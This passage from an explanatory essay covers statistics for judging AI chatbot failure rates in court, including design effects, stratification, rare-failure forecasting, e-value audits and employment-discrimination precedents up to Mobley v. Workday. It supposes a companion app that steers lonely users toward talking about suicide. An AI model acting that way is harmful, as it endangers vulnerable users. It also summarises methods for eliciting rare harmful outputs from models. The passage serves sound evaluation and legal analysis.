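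### The binomial model

Most disputes will involve tests that found some failures. Suppose an investigator picks 200 prompts at random from the questions users ask a chatbot about medicines, and runs each one 10 times. If 40 of the 2,000 outputs are labeled harmful, and every label is correct, the estimated failure rate is 2%. Suppose also that the parties agree that a 1% rate would be acceptable.

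The simplest way to put an interval around the estimate is the binomial model, which assumes a fixed number of independent draws with the same failure rate p. The probability of exactly k failures in n draws is then

n!/(k!(n − k)!) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically differs from the true rate by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it is √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000), or about 0.31 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 1.4% to 2.6%. The acceptable rate of 1% is well below this range, so on this analysis the claimant has a strong case.

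Kaye and Stern explain that the size of the population usually has little effect on the precision of an estimated average or rate. So it is usually a weak objection that 2,000 outputs are a tiny fraction of the billions a company's chatbot produces. They also warn that a larger sample does not protect against bias, so 20,000 badly chosen prompts may be worse than 200 well-chosen ones.

The 1.96 rule is an approximation that works poorly when failures are few. In *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters found that one model failed a minimum safety standard in 3 of 90 cases. The rule gives an interval from −0.4% to 7.0%, but a failure rate cannot be negative. The exact interval, calculated from binomial probabilities, runs from 0.7% to 9.4%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that intervals based on this approximation usually understate the uncertainty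 badly in small tests. They recommend other methods when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

### Ten draws from one prompt

The binomial model has a bigger problem in the hypothetical case, because ten draws from the same prompt are not ten independent pieces of evidence about the chatbot. Some questions are much more likely than others to produce a harmful answer. Once an investigator has seen a prompt produce several harmful answers, another one is unsurprising and provides little evidence about how the chatbot answers the other questions users ask.

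The within-prompt correlation, written ρ, measures this. It is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between prompts, and the 40 failures could reflect very different values of it:

- If ρ is 0, every prompt has the same 2% failure rate, and the 40 failures will be scattered over about 37 prompts.
- If ρ is about 0.5, the failures might come from eight prompts that each fail half the time, while the other 192 never fail.
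- If ρ is 1, four prompts fail every time and the rest never do.

Statisticians correct for the correlation with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of draws per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten draws per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 2,000 draws therefore contain only as much information as about 364 independent draws (2,000/5.5). The standard error grows by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3, and the interval widens to between 0.6% and 3.4%, which now includes the acceptable 1%.

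Even the corrected interval is rough. Kaur calls this use of an effective sample size a first approximation and recommends a model that allows each prompt its own failure rate. Wilson's formula, which works better for low rates, gives about 1.0% to 4.0% for the same 364 draws, so the acceptable rate is right at the edge of the interval. A case this close should not depend on the choice of formula, so it would be sensible to test more prompts.

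These corrections are old, but AI developers were slow to adopt them. Miller (2024), who worked at Anthropic, complained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the literature on AI testing had largely ignored how other sciences analyze experiments. In Miller's illustration, a reading test called DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

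Developers' reports do not always contain the figures that an outsider needs for the correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, which reports a test of 328 harmful prompts with five draws each. On four prompts, at least one response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.3% to 3.1%. The documentation does not give the number of responses, out of 1,640, that scored this way. It reports only that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses. The total could be anything from 5 to 18, so the rate per response could be anything from 0.3% to 1.1%.

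### More draws or more prompts

Running the same prompts more often seems an easy way to strengthen the evidence, but it soon stops helping. If B is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance between draws from the same prompt, the variance of the estimated rate with N prompts and m draws each is

(B + W/m)/N.

Adding prompts shrinks the whole expression, whereas taking more draws per prompt shrinks only the W/m term. The table applies the formula to the hypothetical case, keeping the estimate at 2% and the correlation at 0.5.

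| Prompts | Draws per prompt | Total draws | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.6% to 3.4% |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.6% to 3.4% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.4% to 2.6% |

Increasing the draws from 2,000 to 20,000 narrows the interval too little to show after rounding. If the original 2,000 draws had each used a different prompt, they would have justified the narrow interval that the investigator wrongly claimed at the start.

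Measured correlations can exceed 0.5. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Among the 14 models with comparable settings, the correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the median model's interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. The experiment used a low temperature of 0.3 and did not test for harmful outputs, so the figures may not carry over to a companion chatbot at a temperature of 1. An investigator can estimate the correlation for the system under investigation from two or three draws per prompt.

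The formula also assumes that the prompts are a sample from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy across all similar questions. A claim about users in general is of the second kind, so it needs the wide interval. But if a company had promised a regulator that its chatbot would answer 200 listed questions safely, those questions would be the whole population. Differences between them would then cause no sampling error, and the interval would be 1.6% to 2.4%, narrower than the naive one.

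Reruns are most useful when the dispute concerns a particular prompt, such as the one a claimant sent. *The Instability of Safety* found that using the majority of three draws instead of a single draw cut the share of misclassified prompts from about 7.5% to 5%, judged against the majority of 20. Reruns can also show how a setting affects known prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran prompts 100 times at each of several temperatures and found failure rates of about 5.5% at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. Broadwater calls the differences statistically stable because of the large number of draws, which is reasonable for the prompts tested, but repeating those prompts gives little evidence about whether others would show the same increase.

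To test whether a safer design would have failed less, the investigator should give both systems the same prompts and calculate the difference prompt by prompt, so that a hard question counts against both equally. In one of Miller's examples, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used a paired design, with eight responses from each model to each of 200 prompts. It notes that the benefit is lost if the analysis separates the models' responses to the same prompt.

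### Strata and weights

A simple random sample may contain too few of the prompts that matter most. If 1% of questions about medicines concern overdoses, a random sample of 200 questions will include about two of them. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each.

Suppose the investigator had drawn 100 prompts about overdoses and 100 about other questions, again with ten draws each, and that 38 of the 40 harmful outputs came from the overdose prompts. The failure rate is 3.8% for overdose questions and 0.2% for the rest. The plain average is still 2%, but it no longer estimates the failure rate in actual use, because it treats overdose questions as half of all questions when they are only 1%. To estimate the overall rate, the investigator must weight each stratum by its share of actual use: 0.01 × 3.8%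 + 0.99 × 0.2%, or about 0.24%.

A company will want to quote the overall rate of 0.24%, and a claimant the 3.8% rate for overdose questions. Both figures are correct, and which one is relevant depends on whether the alleged defect concerns medical questions generally or overdoses in particular. The overall rate is much less certain, because more than four-fifths of it comes from two harmful outputs, possibly to the same prompt. Its weights also need supporting evidence, and usually only the company knows how often its users ask about overdoses.

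### Failures too rare to count

Direct counting becomes impractical when a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Several methods try to estimate rare failures from far fewer draws.

A prompt can produce a harmless output and still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this probability the prompt's elicitation probability. If n users each send one prompt, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 1,000 prompts with a probability of 0.1% each, that is about 63%.

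The prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities usually account for most of the risk, and a small test probably misses them, so the researchers extrapolate. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, in most experiments by reading the probability of a specific harmful text directly from the model. They convert each value into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. Under fairly general conditions, these scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

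In one comparison, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000 attempts at misuse, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough for a developer deciding whether to investigate further, but a court comparing a failure rate with an acceptable one would usually need more precision. The method also assumes that test prompts and real-world prompts come from the same population, and its forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happened to score highest.

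Another approach is to make failures common on purpose. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model, collects its harmful outputs, and reweights them by how much less likely the original model was to produce them. With 500 draws, this method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary draws would show no failure 95% of the time. But an outsider who can only send prompts to a commercial chatbot cannot normally make an unsafe version of it or read its probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of responses that consume extreme amounts of computing resources, for ten open-weight and two frontier models. Its estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompts, so this method also needs a well-defined population of prompts.

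### Searching through many results

An investigator who looks in enough places will find an apparent excess of failures somewhere. Suppose a chatbot has an acceptable failure rate on each of 20 topics, and each topic is tested separately with a 5% false-positive rate. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report that mentions only the topic with the alarming result would be misleading.

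Kaye and Stern give the example of a coin. Ten heads in the first ten tosses is strong evidence that the coin is biased, because a fair coin has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that result. But a run of ten heads somewhere in a few thousand tosses is likely even with a fair coin.

One remedy is to adjust the p-values. Holm's method multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In *PresenceBench*, one way of adapting a chatbot to the user's state failed the safety standard in 6 of 72 cases, and the unmodified chatbot failed in 1 of 72. The p-value was 0.116 before adjustment and 0.579 after. The paper sensibly treats the difference as a hypothesis for further study, since with so few failures the test could easily have missed a real difference.

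American courts do not insist on a particular adjustment for multiple comparisons. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), an age-discrimination case that Kaye and Stern discuss, an expert found statistically significant disparities in three of five overlapping groups of older workers. The appeals court held that the rules on expert evidence did not require a specific, conservative correction. Kaye and Stern say researchers should disclose how many comparisons they made, and that no correction will help much if an analyst has tried and discarded a variety of models. With a chatbot, an investigator who notices a suspicious topic can often simply collect new prompts on that topic and test it again, counting only the new results, instead of relying on a correction.

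### Testing until a failure appears

Anyone who keeps running a prompt with a nonzero failure rate will eventually see a failure. That failure proves the system can produce the harmful output, but stopping there biases the estimated failure rate upward. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and many investigators each stop at their first failure and report one divided by their number of runs. Their reported rates will average about 7 in 1,000, because the few who see a failure early report very high rates. The problem is worse if an investigator saves only the harmful conversation, since nobody can then tell whether it took three runs or 30,000.

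Checking a p-value after every draw and stopping once it falls below 0.05 raises the false-positive rate above 5%. The 5% rate holds for one look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance, and each further look adds another chance of a false positive. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps looking long enough is certain to get one.

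### Tests that can stop at any time

Fixing the sample size in advance avoids the problem but is inconvenient, because the investigator may run out of money, the developer may withdraw the model, or failures may be so frequent that continuing is pointless. Tests based on e-values let the investigator stop at any time. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that cannot be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

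An investigator can test the hypothesis that the failure rate is 1% or lower by betting against it, starting with an imaginary $1. Each harmful output multiplies the money by 3, and each harmless one multiplies it by about 0.98. Each multiplier is the probability of that output at a failure rate of 3%, divided by its probability at 1% (0.03/0.01 and 0.97/0.99). If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.97/0.99 = 1, so the bet breaks even on average. At lower rates, it loses money on average.

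No rule for when to quit can make a fair bet profitable on average. Suppose the money reached $20 in more than 5% of fair games. A player who quit at $20 would then end with more than 5% of $20, or $1, on average, which is impossible because they started with $1. So an investigator who reports an excess only when the money reaches $20 has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, however often they check and whenever they stop. This result is called Ville's inequality. For any other false-positive rate α, the threshold is 1/α dollars. If the chatbot fails 3% of the time, the money takes roughly 250 draws on average to reach $20.

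The method derives from the sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the two are equivalent if Wald's test has no rule for stopping early in the system's favor. The drawback of the method's flexibility is that an e-value test often uses less than the full 5% allowance for false positives, and so may need more data than a test with a fixed plan, which can use all of it.

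When observations are related, *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) bets on independent groups of them instead of on each one. In the hypothetical case, an investigator who wrongly bet separately on each of the 2,000 draws would finish with about $52, which would look like strong evidence that the rate exceeds 1%. The correct procedure makes one bet per prompt. The multiplier for each bet rises linearly with the share of the prompt's ten outputs that are harmful, from 0.98 if none are to 3 if all are. If eight prompts failed half the time and the other 192 never failed, the investigator would finish with only about $5, well short of the threshold.

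Zhou, Vossler and colleagues extend the approach to audits in which the auditor changes topic to follow up anything suspicious. They test the hypothesis that the system performs acceptably for every group of prompts above a certain size, and 20 observations were sometimes enough to reach a conclusion. Rejecting the hypothesis shows that at least one substantial group of prompts fails too often, which could support a claim about a group such as users who mention an overdose. Because the auditor is looking for failures, the results cannot provide an average failure rate. Failing to reject the hypothesis does not show that the system is safe unless the auditor was good enough to find a problem that existed.

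### p-values and the balance of probabilities

Litigants have tried to convert p-values into legal standards of proof. Kaye and Stern cite *Giles v. Wyeth* (2007) as an example of this error. The plaintiff argued that a p-value of 0.15 "represents 85% certainty" and so easily met the civil standard. Claimants also argue that a court requiring a p-value below 0.05 demands 95% certainty when the law requires 51%. Bexis (2007) calls that argument "hogwash" on a blog by lawyers who defend drug companies.

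Bexis is right that the percentages measure different things. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 health chatbots, of which only 20 are defective, meaning that their failure rate is excessive. The test flags a chatbot when its p-value is below 0.05, and it has a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%. It will flag about 16 of the 20 defective chatbots and about 49 of the 980 acceptable ones. Only about a quarter of the flagged chatbots are therefore defective, so without other evidence the regulator has not met even the civil standard of proof for any one of them. If 500 of the 1,000 chatbots were defective, about 94% of those flagged by the same test would be defective.

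A claimant can also have a good case with a p-value above 0.05. If 3 of 100 independent draws are harmful and the acceptable rate is 1%, the p-value is about 0.08, which is not statistically significant. But this result is 3.7 times as probable at a rate of 3% as at 1%. If these are the only two possible rates, and the other evidence makes them equally likely, the probability that the rate is 3% is 3.7/4.7, or about 79%, which would satisfy the balance of probabilities.

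This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before the test by how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. It answers the question the court has to decide, but someone must supply the starting odds. In a chatbot case, those odds might be based on internal warnings or earlier failures of the same kind, and the parties will disagree about them. According to Kaye and Stern, American courts have rarely used such analyses outside parentage testing and the interpretation of mixed DNA samples. A judge can follow the logic without putting a number on the starting odds, and should not dismiss an otherwise well-supported claim just because the result of a small test was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

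### The cost of each kind of error

The 5% significance level is a convention, and the right threshold for action depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Acting against a system makes sense when the probability of a defect, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the probability of no defect multiplied by the harm of a false alarm. If a missed defect is L times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability of a defect must exceed 1/(1 + L). When the two errors are equally harmful, this threshold is 50%, which matches the balance of probabilities. If a missed defect is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 1%. The criminal standard is high because a wrongful conviction is considered much worse than a wrongful acquittal.

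Some commentators have proposed setting the significance level so that false positives and false negatives are equally likely, which they think matches the civil standard of proof. Kaye and Stern reject this because a test's error rate is not the probability that a hypothesis is true. If a test errs 10% of the time in each direction and very few systems are defective, most of the systems it flags will have no defect.

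A civil judge cannot lower the standard of proof just because the alleged defect is dangerous, though the law may treat a lower failure rate as a defect for that reason. A regulator deciding whether to demand records or delay a release often has more freedom. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially finds the higher and lower of two possible failure rates equally likely. The regulator should then approve the release only if a test without failures shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of at least 100. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, this takes 915 independent prompts without a failure. For 0.1% and 0.05% it takes 9,204, and for 0.01% and 0.005%, 92,097.

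Testers should therefore consider the harm from false alarms and from missed defects when they choose a test's size and cutoff, before the test begins. If the acceptable failure rate is 1%, a cutoff of nine failures in 400 answers misses about 60% of systems that fail at 2%. That cutoff is reasonable only if false alarms are very harmful or bad systems are very rare, and neither is likely to be true of a chatbot that gives advice on drug doses.

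## Group statistics in employment discrimination cases

American courts were inferring systemic faults from counts of individual decisions long before the first lawsuits over chatbots. A large employer makes thousands of hiring decisions, almost any of which may have an innocent explanation, and a court has to decide from the totals whether the employer discriminates. Because the law presumes that race, sex or age should make no difference, claimants can use one group's treatment as a benchmark for another's, an advantage that most victims of a harmful AI output lack.

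### Twenty-nine standard deviations

The usual statistical test comes from a case about grand juries. Rodrigo Partida, who had been convicted in Texas, argued that Hidalgo County discriminated against Mexican-Americans in choosing grand jurors. Commissioners selected the jurors largely at their own discretion. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 339 (39%) of the 870 people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years.

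In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court compared this result with what a random draw would produce:

1. The expected number of Mexican-Americans is 870 × 0.791, or about 688.
2. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count would typically stray from 688 by chance, is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12.
3. The shortfall is 688 − 339 = 349 people, or about 29 standard deviations.

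The Court put the probability of such a large departure at less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. It added that with samples this large, a social scientist would doubt that a draw was random if the gap exceeded "two or three standard deviations". Chance alone produces a gap of at least two standard deviations in either direction about 5% of the time, and a gap of at least three about 0.3% of the time. The Court did not choose between two and three, and the choice can decide a borderline case. In *Boykins v. Maggio*, a later challenge to jury selection, 17 of 192 jurors were Black when a random draw would have produced about 27 on average, a gap of almost exactly two standard deviations.

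The calculation applies the binomial model to a count instead of a rate, and it has the same weakness when decisions are related. The same few commissioners wrote each list of 16 to 20 names, so the 870 choices were hardly independent. The result still holds here, because even with a correlation of 0.5 between names on the same list, the gap would be about nine standard deviations.

Justice Powell, dissenting, accepted that chance did not explain the shortfall but thought neutral causes were more likely than an intent to discriminate, partly because three of the five commissioners in Partida's case were Mexican-American. The majority replied that once the statistics had established an initial case, the state had to explain them, and it had not even called the commissioners to testify. The statistics had ruled out only chance, so the result also depended on the rule that placed this burden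 on the state. Powell's objection has less force in a product defect case, because the plaintiff does not have to prove intent. But a developer can still offer neutral explanations for a high failure rate, such as unusual users or prompts.

### One school district, two labor markets

Three months later the Court used the same arithmetic in an employment case, *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The government accused a suburban school district near St. Louis of a pattern of discrimination against Black teachers. The trial judge had found the low number of Black teachers unremarkable because the district also had few Black pupils. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison and said the district's teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the local labor market, but the parties disagreed about which areas that market included.

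In St. Louis County and the city of St. Louis together, 15.4% of teachers were Black. Without the city, which had a policy of trying to keep its teaching staff 50% Black, the figure was 5.7%. Hazelwood hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black, in the two school years after federal employment discrimination law began to cover it. The table gives the gap between the actual and expected number of Black teachers hired, in standard deviations (SD).

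| School year | Black teachers hired | Expected at 15.4% | Gap | Expected at 5.7% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | 10 of 282 | 43 | 5.5 SD | 16 | 1.6 SD |
| 1973–74 | 5 of 123 | 19 | 3.5 SD | 7 | 0.8 SD |
| Both | 15 of 405 | 62 | 6.5 SD | 23 | 1.7 SD |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap if the city is included, but the gap falls short of the Court's rule of thumb if the city is left out. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to choose a benchmark, possibly one between the two, after considering questions such as whether the city's policy had drawn away teachers who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood.

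An intermediate benchmark would probably have favored the government. The two-year gap exceeds two standard deviations for any benchmark above about 6.1%, and three for any above about 7.7%. Justice Stevens, who would have decided for the government at once, noted that a third of the district's new teachers lived in the city and that some other districts in the county had teaching staffs that were 10% Black. With a 10% benchmark, the gap is 4.2 standard deviations.

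Even the 5.7% benchmark helped Hazelwood less than it seems to. One of Stevens's law clerks calculated that random selection would produce a disparity as large as that between 23 and 15 only about 5% of the time. This agrees with the majority's 1.7 standard deviations if the clerk counted only shortfalls. Counting equally large surpluses too would roughly double the probability. Stevens also pointed out that a shortfall too small to prove discrimination is not evidence that there was none.

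The Court also wanted figures for teachers hired after the law took effect. In the first year, only 16 of the district's 1,107 teachers were Black, more than six standard deviations below expectation even at 5.7%, but most of the 1,107 had been hired before the law. A failure rate that mixes several versions of a chatbot is open to the same objection.

The best comparison would have been with the people who applied, but the parties disagreed about whether the records showed how many applicants were Black. Justice White joined the *Hazelwood* majority but expressed reservations about its relative neglect of applicant data, in an opinion that also covered *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977).

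### From a regular practice to individual victims

*Hazelwood* relied on *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), which the Court had decided the previous month. The government had sued a trucking company for keeping Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its better-paid long-distance driving jobs. These workers made up about 9% of the company's employees, but only 13 of its 1,828 long-distance drivers. The government also presented more than 40 specific instances of discrimination, which helped show that the numbers reflected actual decisions.

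*Teamsters* divides a case of this kind into two stages. In the first stage, the government must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that discrimination was the employer's standard procedure, "the regular rather than the unusual practice". It does not have to show that each person it wants to help was a victim. The employer can respond that the figures are wrong, that they reflect hiring from before the law applied, or that it made too few decisions to support any inference.

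If the government wins, the court decides in the second stage who gets back pay or a job. If a person applied during the period of discrimination and was rejected, the court presumes that the rejection was part of the practice. The employer can rebut this by proving a lawful reason, such as the applicant's lack of qualifications or the absence of a vacancy. Someone who never applied can also qualify, but must prove that they would have applied if the discrimination had not made it futile.

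Hazelwood hired about 47 fewer Black teachers than expected at the 15.4% benchmark, but that shortfall does not show which rejected applicants would otherwise have been hired. The *Teamsters* presumption puts the burden of resolving that uncertainty on the employer, which made the decisions and should know the reasons for them.

A court could treat a stochastic system similarly. Once claimants had proved that a version of a chatbot failed too often on questions about overdoses, the developer would have to show that a particular user's harmful answer had some other cause. This seems fair if the defect accounts for most such answers, but less so if a sound system would have given nearly as many. The developer may also be unable to show another cause, because developers often cannot say why a model produced a particular sentence.

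### Pay gaps and omitted variables

Proving pay discrimination takes more than a count, because salaries depend on education, experience and many other factors. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the evidence against North Carolina's Agricultural Extension Service was a multiple regression, which estimates the relationship between one factor and an outcome while holding other measured factors constant. In 1974, Black employees earned on average $331 less than white employees with the same education, job title and years of service. In 1975, the gap was $395.

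The lower courts rejected the regressions because they omitted some influences on pay, such as differences between counties. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that leaving out a variable normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it, although some regressions are too incomplete to be relevant at all. Claimants have to prove discrimination by a preponderance of the evidence, which does not require them to measure every influence on pay. The Court also criticized the defendants for listing other factors that affect pay without trying to show that accounting for them would eliminate the gap.

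That criticism applies to a common defense of AI systems. A developer who blames a high failure rate on difficult prompts should have to show that the prompts were more difficult, and by enough to explain the rate. The manufacturers in the British hip case at least offered a reanalysis of the data.

Adding variables can also hide a problem. If an employer refuses to promote Black staff, comparing only people with the same job title removes part of the discrimination from the estimate. Similarly, suppose a companion app steers lonely users toward talking about suicide and then handles those conversations no worse than its rivals. An analysis that adjusts for the share of conversations about suicide will miss the harm caused by the steering.

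### Disparate impact

The government's cases against Hazelwood and the trucking company alleged intentional discrimination. American law also recognizes disparate impact, in which an apparently neutral practice excludes one group more than another without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court accepted this theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about an employer's test and diploma requirements. Disparate impact resembles product liability more closely than *Castaneda* does, because the claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended harm.

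*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) extended disparate impact analysis to subjective employment decisions. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, had applied for four promotions, and all four went to white candidates. The bank had no formal criteria and left the choice to supervisors. The Court held that an employer could not avoid disparate impact claims by replacing a test with unguided discretion. Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices, added that the claimant must identify the specific practice and show a disparity large enough to suggest that the practice caused it, but she declined to set a numerical threshold.

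Identifying the practice is difficult when a selection process has many connected parts. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, claimants can therefore challenge the whole process if they show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That could help a claimant who can measure what an AI system does but cannot say whether the training data, the model or a filter is responsible. The Act also allows an employer to defend a practice that has a disparate impact by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

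### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies had offered their own threshold, the four-fifths rule, in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was less than 80% of the highest group's. If an employer hires 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age.

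The rule measures the size of a disparity, while *Castaneda*'s test measures how hard it would be to explain by chance. The two can conflict, as in these three cases, of which only the second is real:

| Case | Higher group selected | Lower group selected | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 50% | 1.6 SD |
| Police promotion exam | 455 of 508 | 50 of 64 | 87% | 2.7 SD |
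| Large hiring platform | 100,000 of 1 million | 98,000 of 1 million | 98% | 4.7 SD |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule with a disparity that could easily be due to chance, while the platform passes comfortably with a disparity that chance explains very poorly. Under the guidelines, a difference too small to fail the rule could still count as adverse impact if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a difference large enough to fail might not count if the numbers were small.

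Courts disagree about whether a claimant must show practical significance, meaning that the disparity is large enough to matter. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), a New York appeals court found the racial disparity in results on a written exam too small. The disparity would no longer have been statistically significant if two more Black candidates had passed. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), another appeals court refused to require practical significance, which it thought too vague to serve as a separate legal test. In that case, about 1.3% of Black police officers and cadets had failed a hair test for drugs over eight years, compared with 0.3% of white ones.

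The Boston figures also show that the size of a disparity depends on whether an analyst counts passes or failures. Black officers passed the test 99% as often as white officers but failed it more than four times as often. The second ratio seems more informative, since an officer who failed could lose the job. For the same reason, a four-fifths rule applied to a chatbot's rate of safe outputs would be almost useless. A system that is safe in 99.99% of English conversations and 99.9% of Spanish ones would pass easily, even though it would harm Spanish speakers ten times as often as English speakers.

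In very large samples, even small differences can be statistically significant, and AI companies hold records of millions of decisions. With that much data, a court should focus less on whether a difference is real and more on whether it is large enough to need a remedy. The Boston court was right that claimants should not have to meet an undefined standard, but measuring a gap of 0.2 percentage points in a million people does not make the gap more serious.

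### After the 2025 executive order

In April 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and in it he directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment discrimination laws, then instructed its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025.

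An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the 1991 Act still lets workers bring disparate-impact claims in court. Many states have similar laws. Claimants have mostly lost practical help from federal agencies, which can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins. They have also lost some official support for claims about software. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the EEOC had backed the plaintiff earlier in that case, citing guidance on AI and adverse impact that the agency later deleted.

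Age claims have a weaker legal basis. The 1991 provision does not cover them, and they depend on a 2005 Supreme Court decision that interpreted the Age Discrimination in Employment Act to allow disparate-impact claims by employees. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the Act.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case about AI in hiring combines most of these issues. Workday sells software that employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has disabilities, alleges he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer rejected him. He claims the software's recommendations discriminate by race, age and disability. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

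In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can opt into. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The AI's result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

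Workday objected that employers configure the features differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. The judge replied that the question of whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40 concerns the whole group. Statistics can prove a net disparity even if some employers show none. She cited a passage in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) about employers that use one biased test for all applicants. But the order only permitted notice to possible members, under a low standard of proof "loosely akin to a plausibility standard". Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so a large amount of data probably exists.

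The plaintiffs have had trouble getting it. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, decided three disputes over evidence that Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, summarize for a law firm's corporate clients:

- Workday could keep its bias tests confidential under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Mentioning the tests in a public "AI Fact Sheet" did not waive the privilege.
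- Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data. Its contracts let it disclose the data under a court order, but it had no right to obtain the data on demand, so the data was not legally under its control.
- Workday did have to produce reports about its own workforce and documents for the federal office that oversees government contractors. It uses the same AI tools as its customers, so the records might show what it knew about disparities.

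The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed Workday's customers for applicant data, but some told them to get it from Workday. Workday and its customers could therefore each refer the plaintiffs to the other, and Beeler encouraged them to find a solution together.

In June 2026 Lin let claims against Workday under California law proceed, and in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

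On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those who joined. The plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation, and did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

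### What the Workday plaintiffs can calculate

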